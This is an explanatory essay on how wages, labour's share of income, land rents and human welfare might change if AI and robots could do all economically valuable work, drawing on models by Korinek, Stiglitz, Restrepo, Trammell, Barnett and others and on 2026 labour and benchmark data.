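# Human welfare, work and identity in a market economy dominated by advanced AI

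## The question and the economics needed to follow it

The economics of full automation studies an economy in which machines can carry out production, including making more machines, without human labour. The technology that would make this possible is called artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that, with robots where needed, can do every kind of economically valuable work people do. No such system exists yet. But AI already completes a fair part of the work that clients buy from freelancers, and economists have begun to work out what would follow if it took over the rest while people kept buying, selling and owning things much as they do now. What would happen to wages, and to people who own little besides their ability to work? How would people spend their days, and would some of them alter or copy their own minds to keep up?

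### The working assumption

Most economic models of this future assume that AI does most or all production while markets, contracts and private property survive. In these models, a firm keeps the income from its robots, landlords still collect rent, and courts still enforce debts.

Korinek (2024), in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, explicitly makes the technological half of the assumption, that AGI will arrive within the foreseeable future and that robots running on it will soon afterwards do any physical work a person can do. He assumes this for clarity, to set aside uncertainty about dates, and thinks his account of the economic problems is directionally correct even if full AGI does not arrive in the near future.

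The legal half usually gets less attention. Korinek and Stiglitz (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment*, discuss politics only in a footnote, calling it a complementary and perhaps harder question. Alex Imas, director of AGI economics research at Google DeepMind, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that neither his models nor those of his fellow guest Phil Trammell, head of economics at the research group Epoch AI, include any political economy.

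Assuming that markets and property rights will persist is partly a matter of convenience, but the better reason is that wages, rents and returns are prices, which would not exist without markets and enforceable ownership. Holding institutions fixed also isolates the effect of the technology. Imas puts little weight on any single economist's forecast, given the profession's record, and would rather see many forecasts pooled in prediction markets. He thinks economists can usefully start from an outcome, such as wages shrinking to nothing as a share of income, and ask what would have to be scarce for that to happen. The results depend on institutions staying fixed, and some writers reject that assumption because they doubt that property rights would outlast the need for human workers.

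### How a bakery's takings become wages and profit

A bakery has one oven. One baker makes 100 loaves a day. A second adds only 80 because the two share the oven, a third adds 60 and a fourth adds 40. A production function gives the output for each combination of inputs, as this schedule does for bakers and an oven. An input's marginal product is the extra output from one more unit of it. With four bakers at work, the marginal product of a baker is 40 loaves, the amount the fourth adds.

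Suppose each loaf brings in $4 after the cost of flour and fuel. The fourth baker is then worth $160 a day to the owner, who will not pay more than that and, if other bakeries are competing for staff, cannot pay much less. All four earn $160, because they are interchangeable and the owner would lose only 40 loaves if any one of them left. Wages come to $640 out of takings of $1,120. The other $480 goes to whoever owns the oven and the shop. The labour share of this small economy is 57% and the capital share 43%. (A bakery that was the only employer in town could pay less, which is why the rule that pay equals marginal product holds only in a competitive market.)

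Now the owner buys a second oven. Four bakers can make 360 loaves between them, and the fourth adds 60 of those, so each baker's pay rises to $240 and the labour share rises to two thirds. Ovens and bakers are complements, meaning that more of one makes the other more valuable. A machine that does everything a baker does is a substitute. If it rents for $50 a day, no owner will pay a person more than $50 a day for the same work.

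Economists measure the difference with the elasticity of substitution, which describes how easily one input can replace another. (They also use it for goods in a household's budget.) If the elasticity is above 1, the inputs are gross substitutes, and adding machines raises capital's share of income. If it is below 1, they are gross complements, and adding machines raises labour's share, as the second oven did. Much of the disagreement about wages under AI is about how large this elasticity is and whether it will change.

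The same tools describe whole economies. For farming societies Korinek writes

Y = A F(T, L)

where Y is output, A the state of technology, T land and L labour. Land was a fixed resource, meaning that nobody could expand its supply at reasonable cost. Population grew until an extra worker produced only enough to stay alive, and pay settled at that level, the subsistence wage. In the industrial economy the function becomes

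Y = A F(K, L)

with K for capital such as machines and buildings. People can keep adding capital, whereas the workforce grows slowly, so labour became the bottleneck. Output in the advanced countries has grown about 20-fold since the Industrial Revolution, and the marginal product of labour rose with it. For an economy with AGI he writes

Y = A F(K, L + M)

where M stands for robots and compute, the stock of computing resources available to run AI. The plus sign is the whole assumption. It treats a unit of M and a unit of human labour as doing the same job, like the $50 machine in the bakery.

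### What counts as being better off

Suppose the machine replaces all four bakers and bread becomes very cheap. One of the bakers now lives on a public payment, or on shares he happened to own. Whether he is better off depends on what we measure.

Economists usually measure how well off he is by consumption, meaning what his income can buy. If the payment covers more food, heating and medicine than his old wage did, he has gained by this measure, and many models include no other. His standing relative to others is a separate matter, since the owner's income may have grown a hundredfold while his doubled. Economists often summarise such gaps with the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0, where everyone has the same, to 1, where one person has everything. Standing also has material consequences, because some things are positional goods, which people value for the rank they confer. Not everyone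 can gain these at once, even when output grows.

Purpose is whether his days contain anything he finds worth doing and whether anybody needs him to do it. It is by far the hardest of the three to measure, but economists do consider it. Korinek and Stiglitz note that jobs may supply meaning as well as wages, and that unless social attitudes change, subsidising jobs could do more for welfare than handing out money. In a 1930 essay, John Maynard Keynes worried about how people would live with too much leisure. Korinek and Stiglitz think recent decades point to another possibility, in which a few rich people face Keynes's problem while most workers' wages fall far below what they once were.

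Consumption, standing and purpose can move in opposite directions, so a forecast of plenty does not resolve worries about status or idleness. Likewise, evidence that people miss their jobs does not show that they are poorer.

### Ricardo, Leontief and the forecasts that failed

The debate is about 200 years old. The English economist David Ricardo at first expected machinery to benefit everyone by making goods cheaper. He retracted this view in 1821, in a chapter he added to the third edition of his *Principles of Political Economy*. He reasoned that a manufacturer who spends on a machine what he used to spend on wages can keep his profit while supporting fewer workers.

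In the conversation with Patel, Imas says Ricardo was right that machines would take over the paid work of his day, but wrong about the effect on employment. By his account, a larger share of prime-age adults is working in 2026 than at any time except around 2000.

Ricardo missed new demand, among other things. As machine-made goods became cheap, households had money left over and spent much of it on services. Economists call the belief that there is a fixed amount of work the lump-of-labour fallacy. But Imas cautions that nothing guaranteed the spare money would go to services rather than to more machine-made goods.

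Work also changed. Most jobs consist of several tasks, and a machine that takes over some of them leaves the worker with the others, or with new ones. A doctor who fills in insurance forms, calls drug companies and sees patients could lose the first two tasks without losing the job.

Trammell adds that, in a sense, nobody has yet completely automated anything. A nearly empty factory still pays for labour through its suppliers, including the labour of the people who built its machines. Across the whole supply chain for American computers and electronic products, capital receives a steady 50% or so of the products' value, and workers receive the rest.

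Some workers lost out even though the economy eventually reached full employment. Telephone exchanges replaced their human operators gradually between 1920 and 1940, well after the technology existed. According to Imas, the operators found other work, but it paid less and was often below their abilities.

Wassily Leontief, a Nobel laureate in economics, did not expect new jobs to keep replacing those lost to machines. In 1983 he compared workers with farm horses, whose role the tractor had first reduced and then eliminated. People went on to buy far more transport and farm produce than before, but this did not restore demand for horses because engines supplied it. AGI, as defined above, can do every task, including new ones, and can staff every stage of the supply chain, so the reasons why earlier forecasts of mass unemployment failed lose most of their force.

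The comparison with horses is weaker than it looks in two ways. Imas points out that buyers cared only about what the horse produced, whereas some buyers may value a service less once a person no longer provides it. The strength of that preference is an open empirical question. Horses also owned nothing, but a person whose wage falls to zero can still live on rent, dividends or a transfer, if he has any.

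### Where things stand in late 2026

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct test of AI at paid work. It uses 240 projects in fields such as game development, product design, architecture and data analysis, most of them past jobs by freelancers on the platform Upwork. Each project includes the finished work of a human professional. The median project had taken a person 11.5 hours and cost $200, and a few took more than 100 hours and cost more than $10,000. An AI agent, a system that carries out long tasks by itself with software tools, receives the client's brief and files. Human evaluators then compare its result with the professional's and judge whether a reasonable client would accept it.

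In October 2025 the best agent successfully completed 2.5% of projects. About eight months later the figure was 16%, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for its own model, Claude Fable 5.2, and about 21% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

That is a very fast rise, but 41% of these projects is much less than 41% of jobs. Mazeika and colleagues covered 23 of Upwork's 64 categories and left out physical work, projects that require dealing with people, and work whose results take time to judge. A test closer to an ordinary office job also found substantial but partial competence. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave AI models regular tasks from their own organisation, such as graphic design and planning research projects,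 and held them to the standard they expect of staff. The two leading models earned 65% of the marks on average. When their colleague Anson Ho had earlier tried to automate his own job, AI failed every task.

Employment figures show little of this so far. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics, in *The Employment Situation* (2026), put unemployment at 4.0% in November, down from 4.5% a year earlier. Payrolls barely changed, falling by 6,000 in the month after an average gain of 67,000 a month over the previous year. Rainey (2026) notes in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* that the labour force shrank by about a million people over the year, and people who stop looking for work no longer count as unemployed. The number in work fell by only about 120,000. The figures do not link the departures to AI, and a wave of retirements would produce the same pattern. Analysts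 disagreed about the report, and one called it "awesomely strong" because most people who want a job have one.

The labour share looks more like what a pessimist would expect. It was 52.7% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). It was 66.2% in late 1960, according to a chart in Phillips (2026), *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*. But the same chart shows the share mostly between 54% and 57% since 2010, so most of the decline came before AI agents could do much. Output per hour grew by 2.4% over the year, barely above the average of 2.2% since 1947. Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, argues in Roytburg (2026), *Workers’ share of America’s income is at a record low*, that the recent productivity gains also predate AI. Some economists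 doubt that the labour share has declined over the long run. Imas mentions work that finds no fall when the accounting rules are held constant.

Earlier signs may be visible inside firms. *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (Tsyvinski, 2026) combines records of AI use with 34.8 million job postings from American public companies. It measures a company's exposure to AI agents by how much its share price tends to move with the weekly volume of agent use. Companies one standard deviation more exposed than average had 2.11% lower growth in job postings over the next six months, and 3.20% lower growth over nine. The lower growth was in non-senior jobs, with no statistically significant effect on senior ones. Exposure to AI use in general made no significant difference.

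This fits what Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, said in a November speech covered in Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026). He saw "relatively little displacement" so far, with signs of substitution in some sectors, especially for younger and less experienced workers. However, job postings don't measure employment directly, and share prices are an indirect measure of which companies agents affect. The study also compares companies with one another, so the gap would appear if work moved from exposed companies to the rest, even if total employment had not changed.

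## Wages when machines can do every kind of work

### Machines that replace workers one for one

The simplest model of full automation takes the bakery's $50 machine and lets it do every job in the economy. Korinek and Stiglitz write output as

Y = F(K, H + M)

where K is traditional capital such as buildings and equipment, H is human labour and M is machine labour, which replaces it one for one.

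When machines can do every kind of work, an extra machine shifts income from labour to capital, and capital gains exactly what labour loses. The proof assumes constant returns to scale, meaning that doubling every input doubles output. Paying each input its marginal product then uses up all of output. Adding one small machine raises output by the marginal product of labour, and the machine's owner receives exactly that amount, so existing workers and owners of capital share the same total as before. But labour is now more plentiful relative to capital, so the wage falls and the return on capital rises, changing the two groups' incomes by offsetting amounts.

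If output is Y = K^(1/3) (H + M)^(2/3), then one unit of capital (K) and one of human labour (H), with no machines (M), produce 1, of which workers receive 2/3 and capital 1/3. If M rises from 0 to 7, output rises to 4, the wage halves from 2/3 to 1/3, and capital's income rises from 1/3 to 4/3. A third of capital's gain comes from workers' lost wages. The rest comes from the earnings of machines installed earlier, which fall as later machines compete with them.

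A return four times as high is a strong reason to invest, so suppose capital also grows eightfold. Output rises to 8, and the wage and the return on capital go back to where they started. Workers can buy what they could before, but their total wages of 2/3 are now about 8% of all income, down from 67%. If machines and capital keep growing together, the wage stays the same while labour's share of income approaches zero. Korinek and Stiglitz think this would not be too bad for workers who care only about their absolute income. This outcome depends on production not needing any fixed resource, such as land.

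The effect on wages also depends on how quickly capital catches up. According to Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, doubling the American railway network would be a huge undertaking, whereas the world's supply of compute doubles every few years. AI workers could therefore multiply much faster than the equipment they need, and wages would fall until the equipment caught up. *What about the horses*, a reply to that model, accepts the mechanism but points out that high returns would attract investment and eventually bring wages back up. That could take a long time. Korinek and Stiglitz cite research in which capital takes decades to adjust after a major labour-saving technology.

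The new capital may not go into equipment for people, either. Trammell considers an economy where goods can be produced by machines alone or by people with equipment. Investors move capital between the two methods until it earns the same in each. As machines get better at producing by themselves, equipment for people has to earn more to be worth buying, so people end up with less of it. With the exponents used above, a fourfold improvement in machine-only production cuts each worker's equipment to an eighth and halves the wage, even though nothing in this economy is in fixed supply. Improvements in the tools people use would have the opposite effect, so the outcome depends on which technology advances faster.

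### When people and machines are only partly interchangeable

If labour and AI capital are perfect substitutes, the elasticity of substitution between them is infinite. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (Yango, 2026) allows other values and derives two thresholds. More AI capital lowers the labour share if the elasticity is above 1, but it lowers the wage only if the elasticity is above 1/α, where α is traditional capital's share in production. This second threshold is about 3 when α is 0.33. Between the two thresholds, more AI capital raises wages while reducing labour's share.

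This happens because AI capital raises output per worker, which pushes the wage up, but also competes with workers, which pushes it down. At Yango's baseline elasticity of 2, with traditional capital and hours of work held fixed, 10% more AI capital raises output by about 1.4% and the wage by 0.35%, while the labour share falls by about 1%.

The wage depends heavily on the choice of elasticity. In the economy with one unit of capital and one of human labour, adding the seven units of machine labour previously halved the wage. With an elasticity of 2, the wage instead rises by 54%, even before any new capital is added. The labour share still drops from 67% to 18%.

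Yango regards elasticities above 3 as implausible because published estimates run from about 0.4 to 1.3. I expect those estimates to be a poor guide to AGI, which can by definition do what workers do. They concern labour and capital in general, in economies where most machines were useless without people.

The same caution applies to the most encouraging evidence from the past. The hourly wage equals labour's share of output multiplied by output per hour, so wages can rise while the share falls if output per hour grows enough. In *Resolving the automation paradox*, Autor and Kausik (2026) estimate that the labour share in twelve industrialised countries is above the level that would maximise wages. For the United States, they find that a 1% fall in the share raises wages by 2.4%, and they attribute about 16% of real wage growth between 1954 and 2019 to the share's decline. In the other eleven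 countries as a group, the share rose between 1995 and 2021, which they estimate held wage growth back by about 6%.

They assume that technology or investment caused the decline. If employers' market power caused it, they would expect that power to have lowered wages. Their estimates also depend partly on the choice of units. In the simplest version of their formula, with an elasticity of exactly 1 (their American estimate is 0.92), the wage-maximising labour share is 1/ln(k), where k is capital per hour worked. That number changes if capital is measured in thousands of dollars instead of dollars. The general point that wages can rise while the labour share falls does not depend on the units.

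Average wages can also rise while many workers' wages fall. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (Jackson and Kanik, 2026) divides workers into three groups. AI replaces people who do routine coding, translation or customer service, and their wages fall as AI gets cheaper. Engineers and researchers who build AI see their wages rise faster than GDP, because other firms have to compete with the AI industry for them. Doctors, teachers and managers use AI without being replaced by it, and their wages keep pace with GDP.

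Doctors do well in this model because their number is fixed and production always needs them, so they receive a constant share of a growing total. Once AI can do their work, they are in the same position as the translators. The model therefore describes partial automation, and its favorable prediction for doctors would not hold under AGI.

### A wage set by the price of compute

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, leaves no job permanently out of reach. He assumes that for every kind of work some finite amount of compute can do it, and that total compute grows without limit. Where the work is physical, he treats compute as a bundle that includes energy. The quantity of any kind of work is

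X = L + Q/α

where L is the human labour spent on it, Q the compute, and α the compute needed to match one unit of human labour. (This α has nothing to do with Yango's.) It may be so large that automating the work is possible but pointless.

Restrepo then separates two kinds of work. As the economy grows, either the quantity of bottleneck work keeps growing or its price rises without limit. Producing energy, moving goods and advancing science are likely examples. Supplementary work can stay at a fixed quantity and a moderate price while the rest of the economy grows. He suggests hospitality, crafts and design as examples, and thinks academic economics may belong there too.

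All bottleneck work is eventually automated. If people alone did some of it, its price would rise as the rest of the economy grew, until using compute cost less and firms switched to it.

From that point compute sets the value of human work. Suppose matching an engineer for a year takes 1,000 units of compute, and each unit adds $80 of output wherever firms use it. Hiring her frees 1,000 units for other purposes, so she adds $80,000. If all work is bottleneck work, total output is

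Y = A × (Q + human labour measured in compute)

where A is the output from one unit of compute, here $80. Before AGI, compute and labour multiplied each other, and more computers made an engineer more valuable. In this formula they only add up. Doubling Q roughly doubles output once compute is plentiful, but the engineer still adds $80,000.

When machines can do every kind of work, a worker cannot earn more than the cost of the compute needed to replace her, because a firm could buy the compute instead. A waiter whose work remains unautomated keeps his job because he earns less than that compute would cost, so his job is unlikely to be a source of rising pay.

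The cap that machines put on wages need not be low. Trammell argues that people will pay a great deal for a kilowatt-hour of electricity if a robot can use it to do a person's job. He is responding to the common worry that nobody will pay a decent wage for work a robot can do for the cost of a kilowatt-hour.

Labour's share of income can be no larger than human compute divided by the sum of human and machine compute. Because machine compute keeps growing and human compute does not, the share tends to zero. That may be a long way off. Restrepo estimates that a human brain performs 10^16 to 10^18 operations per second and that the world's computers together perform about 10^21, the equivalent of only 1,000 to 100,000 brains. On the same estimate, eight billion people perform between 8 × 10^25 and 8 × 10^27.

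At today's level of compute that ceiling is above 99.99%, so it hardly limits the share. For the ceiling to fall to 1%, compute would have to grow by a factor of 8 million to 800 million. That is 23 to 30 doublings, or roughly 46 to 59 years at one doubling every two years. At the 10^54 operations per second that Restrepo cites as a possible long-run total, the share would be less than one part in 10^26. These calculations count each person as a whole brain's worth of computation. If AI can match the hardest parts of a job with far less, the ceiling would fall much sooner.

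### A floor under total wages

Restrepo also proves that workers as a group earn at least as much after AGI as they did before any automation. Suppose 1% of the workforce, with a typical mix of skills, moved to a zone without AI and produced in the old way. Under constant returns, their output would equal 1% of the old wage bill. The economy they left would lose their contribution, 1% of the new wage bill. A competitive market already gets the most it can out of its resources, so the move cannot raise total output. The new wage bill must therefore be at least as large as the old one.

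This result differs from the example in which seven machines halved the wage because Restrepo's settlers need only their own labour. In the example they would also need capital, and its rent has quadrupled. Workers who owned the capital would be better off, since wages and capital income together rose from 1 to 5/3. Restrepo acknowledges that when production needs other scarce resources, his proof does not hold for wages alone, and only the combined income of workers and the owners of those resources is guaranteed not to fall.

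Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, object that Restrepo compares full automation with no automation, when people today work in a partly automated economy and could lose wages that partial automation has given them. They cite research by Autor and Thompson showing that wages have historically fallen when automation took over workers' most expert tasks. They also fear that the owners of AI systems could gain enough political power to stop paying workers their marginal product.

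They also have doubts about constant returns. Restrepo's function maps work to consumers' satisfaction, and as people get richer they spend a larger share of their income on health care, education and entertainment. On the definition of AGI, Thompson and colleagues doubt that any amount of compute could replace an athlete, but this matters little to the model. Growth requires only that enough tasks be automated for output to expand without limit, and sport is probably not one of the tasks needed.

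Workers do better in Restrepo's extension to scientific research than in his main model. When AI also does research, advancing technology multiplies all output, including the part that people produce, so the formula implies that wages grow at the rate of technological progress. Output grows even faster, so the labour share still goes to zero.

### The path to full automation

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) shows the objection about starting points most clearly. It divides work into very small tasks that differ in complexity, all of which are needed for production. Machines can do every task below a certain complexity, and that limit rises over time. At first automation raises wages, because capital takes over some tasks and people concentrate on the rest. But as the remaining tasks become fewer, there are eventually more people than those tasks need, and the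 extra workers have to work alongside machines for what a machine earns.

The drop can be sudden. In one example, where capital is ten times as plentiful as labour, wages rise until machines can do about 80% of tasks. Wages then fall by about 85%, reaching their lowest point when machines can do 91% of tasks and only people can do the rest.

Korinek and Suh simulate four paths:

| Path | Tasks machines can do | Wages |
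|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining tasks each year, never all of them | Rise with output, at about 2% a year |
| AGI in 20 years | All tasks after 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before year 20 |
| AGI in 5 years | All tasks after 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Burst of automation | A large fraction quickly, with a long tail left over | Collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

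In the last case wages recover because capital keeps accumulating until people are scarce again in the tasks that remain. Even without AGI, fast automation could produce a decade of very low wages. When some tasks always remain, the outcome depends on how fast automation proceeds relative to saving. With the parameters in the simulations, long-run wage growth is fastest when machines take over 9% of the remaining tasks each year, and wages collapse if the rate goes above 18%.

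Their parameters imply that the wage falls by nearly two thirds, from about 1.40 at the start to 0.50 after full automation. Workers in this model would also earn 0.50 with no automation at all, so Restrepo's floor holds here, but it does not prevent the fall from 1.40.

The figure of 0.50 deserves little weight in itself. Trammell argues that today's data cannot determine where wages would end up once capital can fully replace labour, and that an equally reasonable way to set up the calculation could give an arbitrarily different answer. Korinek and Suh also hold general technology fixed in these simulations. When they let AI speed up research, the returns to labour rise along with those to capital. But in their model a fixed resource eventually lowers wages, even if some tasks always remain for people.

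In Restrepo's account, the transition depends on whether compute or better algorithms are in short supply. If AI systems can already do the work but compute is scarce, firms first automate the tasks that need the least compute. People move gradually to the harder ones, and total wages rise throughout, although some workers' pay falls for a while. If compute is plentiful and firms are waiting for better algorithms, change comes in jumps. Workers whose skills AI still lacks earn large premiums, which disappear as soon as AI acquires those skills. Two people in similar jobs could fare very differently for years, depending on the order in which researchers solve problems.

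Thompson and colleagues expect a mixture, and think limited compute could delay automation for a long time. Annual performance gains in general-purpose microprocessors fell from 52% around the turn of the century to 4% in 2015–2018. They also cite an analysis of jobs that computer vision could already do, in which people remain cheaper for decades even if the cost of automation halves every year. Yango, by contrast, cites an estimate that American spending on AI compute grew by more than 140% a year in 2024 and 2025. Higher spending can make up for slower chip improvement for a time, but without better chips or algorithms, any further increase in computing power requires a proportionate increase in spending.

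### Comparative advantage

Some economists think people could keep well-paid jobs even if AI did everything better. Smith (2024) bases this argument in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* on comparative advantage, the principle that each party to a trade should do the work for which it gives up the least of whatever else it could produce. Ricardo worked out the principle for trade between countries.

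Suppose a unit of compute can write 100 programs or cook 10 meals in an hour, while a person can write one program or cook one meal. AI is better at both, but it gives up ten programs for each meal it cooks, while a person gives up only one. So it makes sense for people to cook, and the owners of compute will trade up to ten programs for a meal. Econlib's *AI and comparative advantage* makes a similar case, because people are short of time and AI is short of compute. When Smith reposted *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* two years later, he stressed that he had called this outcome possible, not certain.

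Restrepo replies that complete specialisation cannot last in a growing economy. If people did all the cooking, the number of meals would stay fixed while programs multiplied. If meals are a bottleneck, their price would rise until it became profitable to have AI cook too. From then on a meal is worth ten programs, however much compute there is. Comparative advantage still holds, since people earn more by cooking than they would by writing programs, but it no longer raises their wages. Similarly, in international trade, a country far larger than its partner makes both goods and sets their relative price.

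If AI becomes five times better at cooking, a meal is worth only two programs, and the cook's wage, measured in programs, falls by 80%. He still has a comparative advantage in cooking, since he gives up only one program to make a meal. As *Why I'm Worried About Job Loss + Thoughts on Comparative Advantage* points out, the principle does not show how high wages will be or how many jobs there will be.

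Steve Newman argues in *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies* that people working in a production system built for machines also can adapt only so far, use valuable inputs less efficiently, and are costly to deal with. Suppose a worker saves a firm $80 of compute a day. Because he is slower than a machine, he ties up equipment that could have earned $50 more, and checking his work and correcting his mistakes costs another $20. He is then worth $10 a day to the firm. If those costs came to $90 instead of $70, the firm would not take him on even for free.

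Restrepo's formula leaves out such costs, since it treats every hour of human work as adding to total output. These costs matter less for a cook with his own kitchen than for someone on an automated production line. People whom no firm wants to hire could still work for one another, as in the zone without AI. But they would need land for homes and food, and energy to run their tools, and they would have to match what the owners of the machines were willing to pay for both.

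## Competition for land, energy and other fixed resources

In the economic models where wages don't fall under full automation, people can build more of everything production needs. But the supply of land, minerals and sunlight is fixed. When production depends on one of these, each new machine leaves less of it for everyone else to work with. Wages can then fall even if factories and equipment grow in number as fast as machine workers do.

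### How one fixed input lowers wages

Suppose output is

Y = K^0.3 × L^0.6 × T^0.1

where K is capital, L is all labour, human and machine together, and T is land. Each exponent is that input's share of income, so landowners receive 10%. Now let K and L both grow a thousandfold while T stays the same. Output grows by a factor of 1,000^0.9, or about 501. A unit of labour earns 0.6Y/L, and because Y has grown about half as much as L, the wage halves. Landowners receive 0.1Y, so their income rises about 501-fold.

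Technical progress could cancel the fall in wages, but it would have to double what the economy gets from the same inputs. That means progress of 2.3% a year if the thousandfold growth takes 30 years, or 0.7% a year if it takes a century, which seems achievable. However, better technology also makes machines more profitable. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) shows that investors therefore build more machines until the return, and the wage with it, stops rising. With a land share of 10%, technical progress of 1% a year supports output growth of about 10% a year but no long-run wage growth.

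Progress of this kind also raises rents by the same proportion as wages. After the doubling, the worker earns what he did at the start, but an acre rents for 1,000 times as much, so he has to work 1,000 times as many hours to rent the same plot.

Wages may still rise if people and machines are imperfect substitutes. In a version of Trammell and Korinek's model where only machines improve, the wage falls only if the elasticity of substitution between people and machines is above 1 divided by land's share of income. The threshold is 10 if land's share is 10%, and 20 if it is 5%. AGI can by definition do the work, so a lower elasticity would have to come from something other than ability, such as customers who insist that a person do it.

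The size of the fall in wages depends far more on how easily other inputs can replace land, which is measured by the elasticity of substitution. The formula above sets this elasticity at 1, which keeps land's share of income at 10%. Korinek and Stiglitz also consider values below 1, where land's share keeps rising. With an elasticity of 0.5 and the same starting shares, output can never exceed ten times its initial level. A thousandfold increase in capital and labour then cuts the wage to about a ten-thousandth of its initial level, and landowners receive 99% of all income. The wage falls to a tenth of its initial level after capital and labour grow 23-fold when the elasticity is 0.5, compared with ten-billion-fold when it is 1.

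Korinek and Stiglitz expect competition for land to redirect research toward ways of using less of it, because inventors would gain most from finding them. Long-run growth would then depend on how fast inventors found these methods.

Current data suggest a mild effect. Trammell and Korinek cite an estimate that natural resources receive less than 5% of income and that this share has not risen appreciably. If land were hard to replace and nobody had found ways to use less of it, the share should have risen as the rest of the economy grew. At a 5% share and an elasticity of 1, the thousandfold expansion of capital and labour lowers wages by 29% instead of 50%. Trammell therefore thinks that ignoring natural resources is a reasonable approximation as long as the economy is not too far from its current state, but an expansion that large would take it very far from there.

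### Housing

Competition for fixed resources can also hurt people as consumers. Even if production needs no land and a worker's wage buys as many manufactured goods as before, he still needs housing. If he always spends 30% of his income on housing and rents rise tenfold, he ends up with a tenth of the space, which is as bad for him as losing half his income. Korinek and Stiglitz expect the effect to be strongest in cities, where rich landowners could take the best locations and workers would move to the edge and commute longer.

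Rents do not have to rise, however. Song (2026), in *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition*, models an economy with an automated good, a fixed good such as housing, and everything else. Cheaper automated goods raise rents only if people spend less on them in total, which frees money to bid for housing. Suppose the economy has resources worth 100, not counting housing, to divide between automated goods and everything else, and people spend as much on rent as on everything else. If total spending on automated goods falls from 60 to 20, spending on everything else rises from 40 to 80, and so do rents. If lower prices instead lead people to buy so many more automated goods that spending on them rises from 60 to 80, rents fall from 40 to 20.

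Korinek and Stiglitz note that demand for food and many manufactured goods grows more slowly than income, which makes rising rents more likely. But some new product of AI, perhaps in medicine, could absorb almost any amount of spending.

In Song's model, a household's share of the housing is a weighted average of its share of purchasing power and its share of the land. If the two weights are equal, a household with average purchasing power and no land gets half the average space, however cheap manufactured goods become. The model leaves out new construction, which is a serious omission if robots can build tall buildings cheaply. But even with such construction, not everyone could live within walking distance of the same park.

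### Barnett's case for wages below subsistence

In a January 2025 essay for Epoch AI, Matthew Barnett estimates that the chance of human wages falling below subsistence is roughly 1 in 3 within 20 years and 2 in 3 within 100. In farming societies, wages could not stay below subsistence for long because hunger reduced the number of workers. Barnett argues that AGI removes this floor because machines can keep working at a wage that would not feed a person. Wages could then fall as far as the cost of running an AGI. He expects that cost to be low relative to what the machine produces, since it does not tire and has no human limits on memory or concentration.

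The 20-year figure depends heavily on how fast physical capital grows. As the railway example showed, machine workers might multiply much faster than the equipment they need. In the formula with land, if labour grows a thousandfold but capital only tenfold, wages fall by 87%, compared with 50% if capital also grows a thousandfold. Scarce land therefore accounts for little of a near-term crash in wages. Barnett recognises that AGI would also speed up construction and research, and finds it plausible that wages would rise for many years after AGI arrives.

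His longer forecast assumes that innovation eventually runs out. Once it slows, nothing offsets the shortage of land and energy. Productivity growth of just 1% a year for 30,000 years would multiply output per unit of input by about 10^129, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. This is a good reason to think growth must end at some point in the next 30,000 years, but it is almost no evidence about whether it will end by 2125.

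Trammell and Barnett give almost exactly the same conditions for a reliable fall in wages, as Barnett noted in a comment on Trammell's post. Machines must be close substitutes for people, and output must less than double when capital and labour both double. The two disagree about how much weight the second condition deserves, given how little of today's income goes to natural resources.

Another reply, from Tabarrok's *AGI Will Not Make Labor Worthless*, is that AGI will cost something to run. A commenter answered that AGI only has to be scalable and cheaper than keeping a person alive. That is the right test for wages, and AGI could pass it even with a running cost. If land grows scarce enough, the cost of keeping a person alive rises too, because food takes land.

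Barnett's forecast is about wages. He is broadly optimistic about welfare because people can have other income, although he does not rule out that they could lose their wealth to expropriation or revolution. According to the formula, when wages halve, 0.6% of landowners' new income would be enough to replace all the wages workers have lost.

### The Malthusian race

Korinek and Stiglitz also ask what happens if people cannot or choose not to assert ownership over very capable AI, so that it earns and spends on its own account. They call the result a Malthusian race, after Thomas Malthus, who argued in 1798 that population grows until scarce resources stop it.

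*Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus* (Korinek, 2018) treats both people and machines as entities that supply labour and use resources to maintain themselves and multiply. People use food and housing to do this, and the biology involved hardly changes. AI entities use energy, silicon and aluminium, and the computing power that a dollar buys has doubled roughly every two years. Machines are also becoming more productive relative to people, so they pull ahead both in earning resources and in using them to multiply.

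In a small version of his model, the size of the human population depends on who owns the land. A country's land initially supports 1 million people at subsistence, and income is split equally between land and labour. Machines then arrive that work as well as a person and cost a tenth as much to keep. If people own all the land, the country can support 2.8 million of them alongside 22 million machines. The machines multiply until the wage just covers their upkeep, which is a tenth of what a person needs, and people get the other nine tenths from rent. If the machines own the land, the same technology supports 100 million machines. A person could then earn only a twentieth of subsistence, so the human population falls to zero.

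Korinek calls the machines in the first case "emancipated but broke". The second case answers the common objection that an economy needs human customers, because machines that buy energy and chips provide all the demand that production requires.

In Korinek and Stiglitz's account, humanity as a whole could gain at first from trading with very productive AI entities, which mostly need things that people have little use for, such as silicon. People with useful skills or intellectual property do especially well, but the incomes of people without such skills already fall at this stage. As AI entities multiply, they compete with people for land and energy, and prices rise beyond what most people can pay.

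Korinek and Stiglitz think the human population could shrink without starvation, simply because more and more people decide they cannot afford to give children the space, education and prospects they want for them. Wages would not recover as the population shrank, because machines would take up the vacated land.

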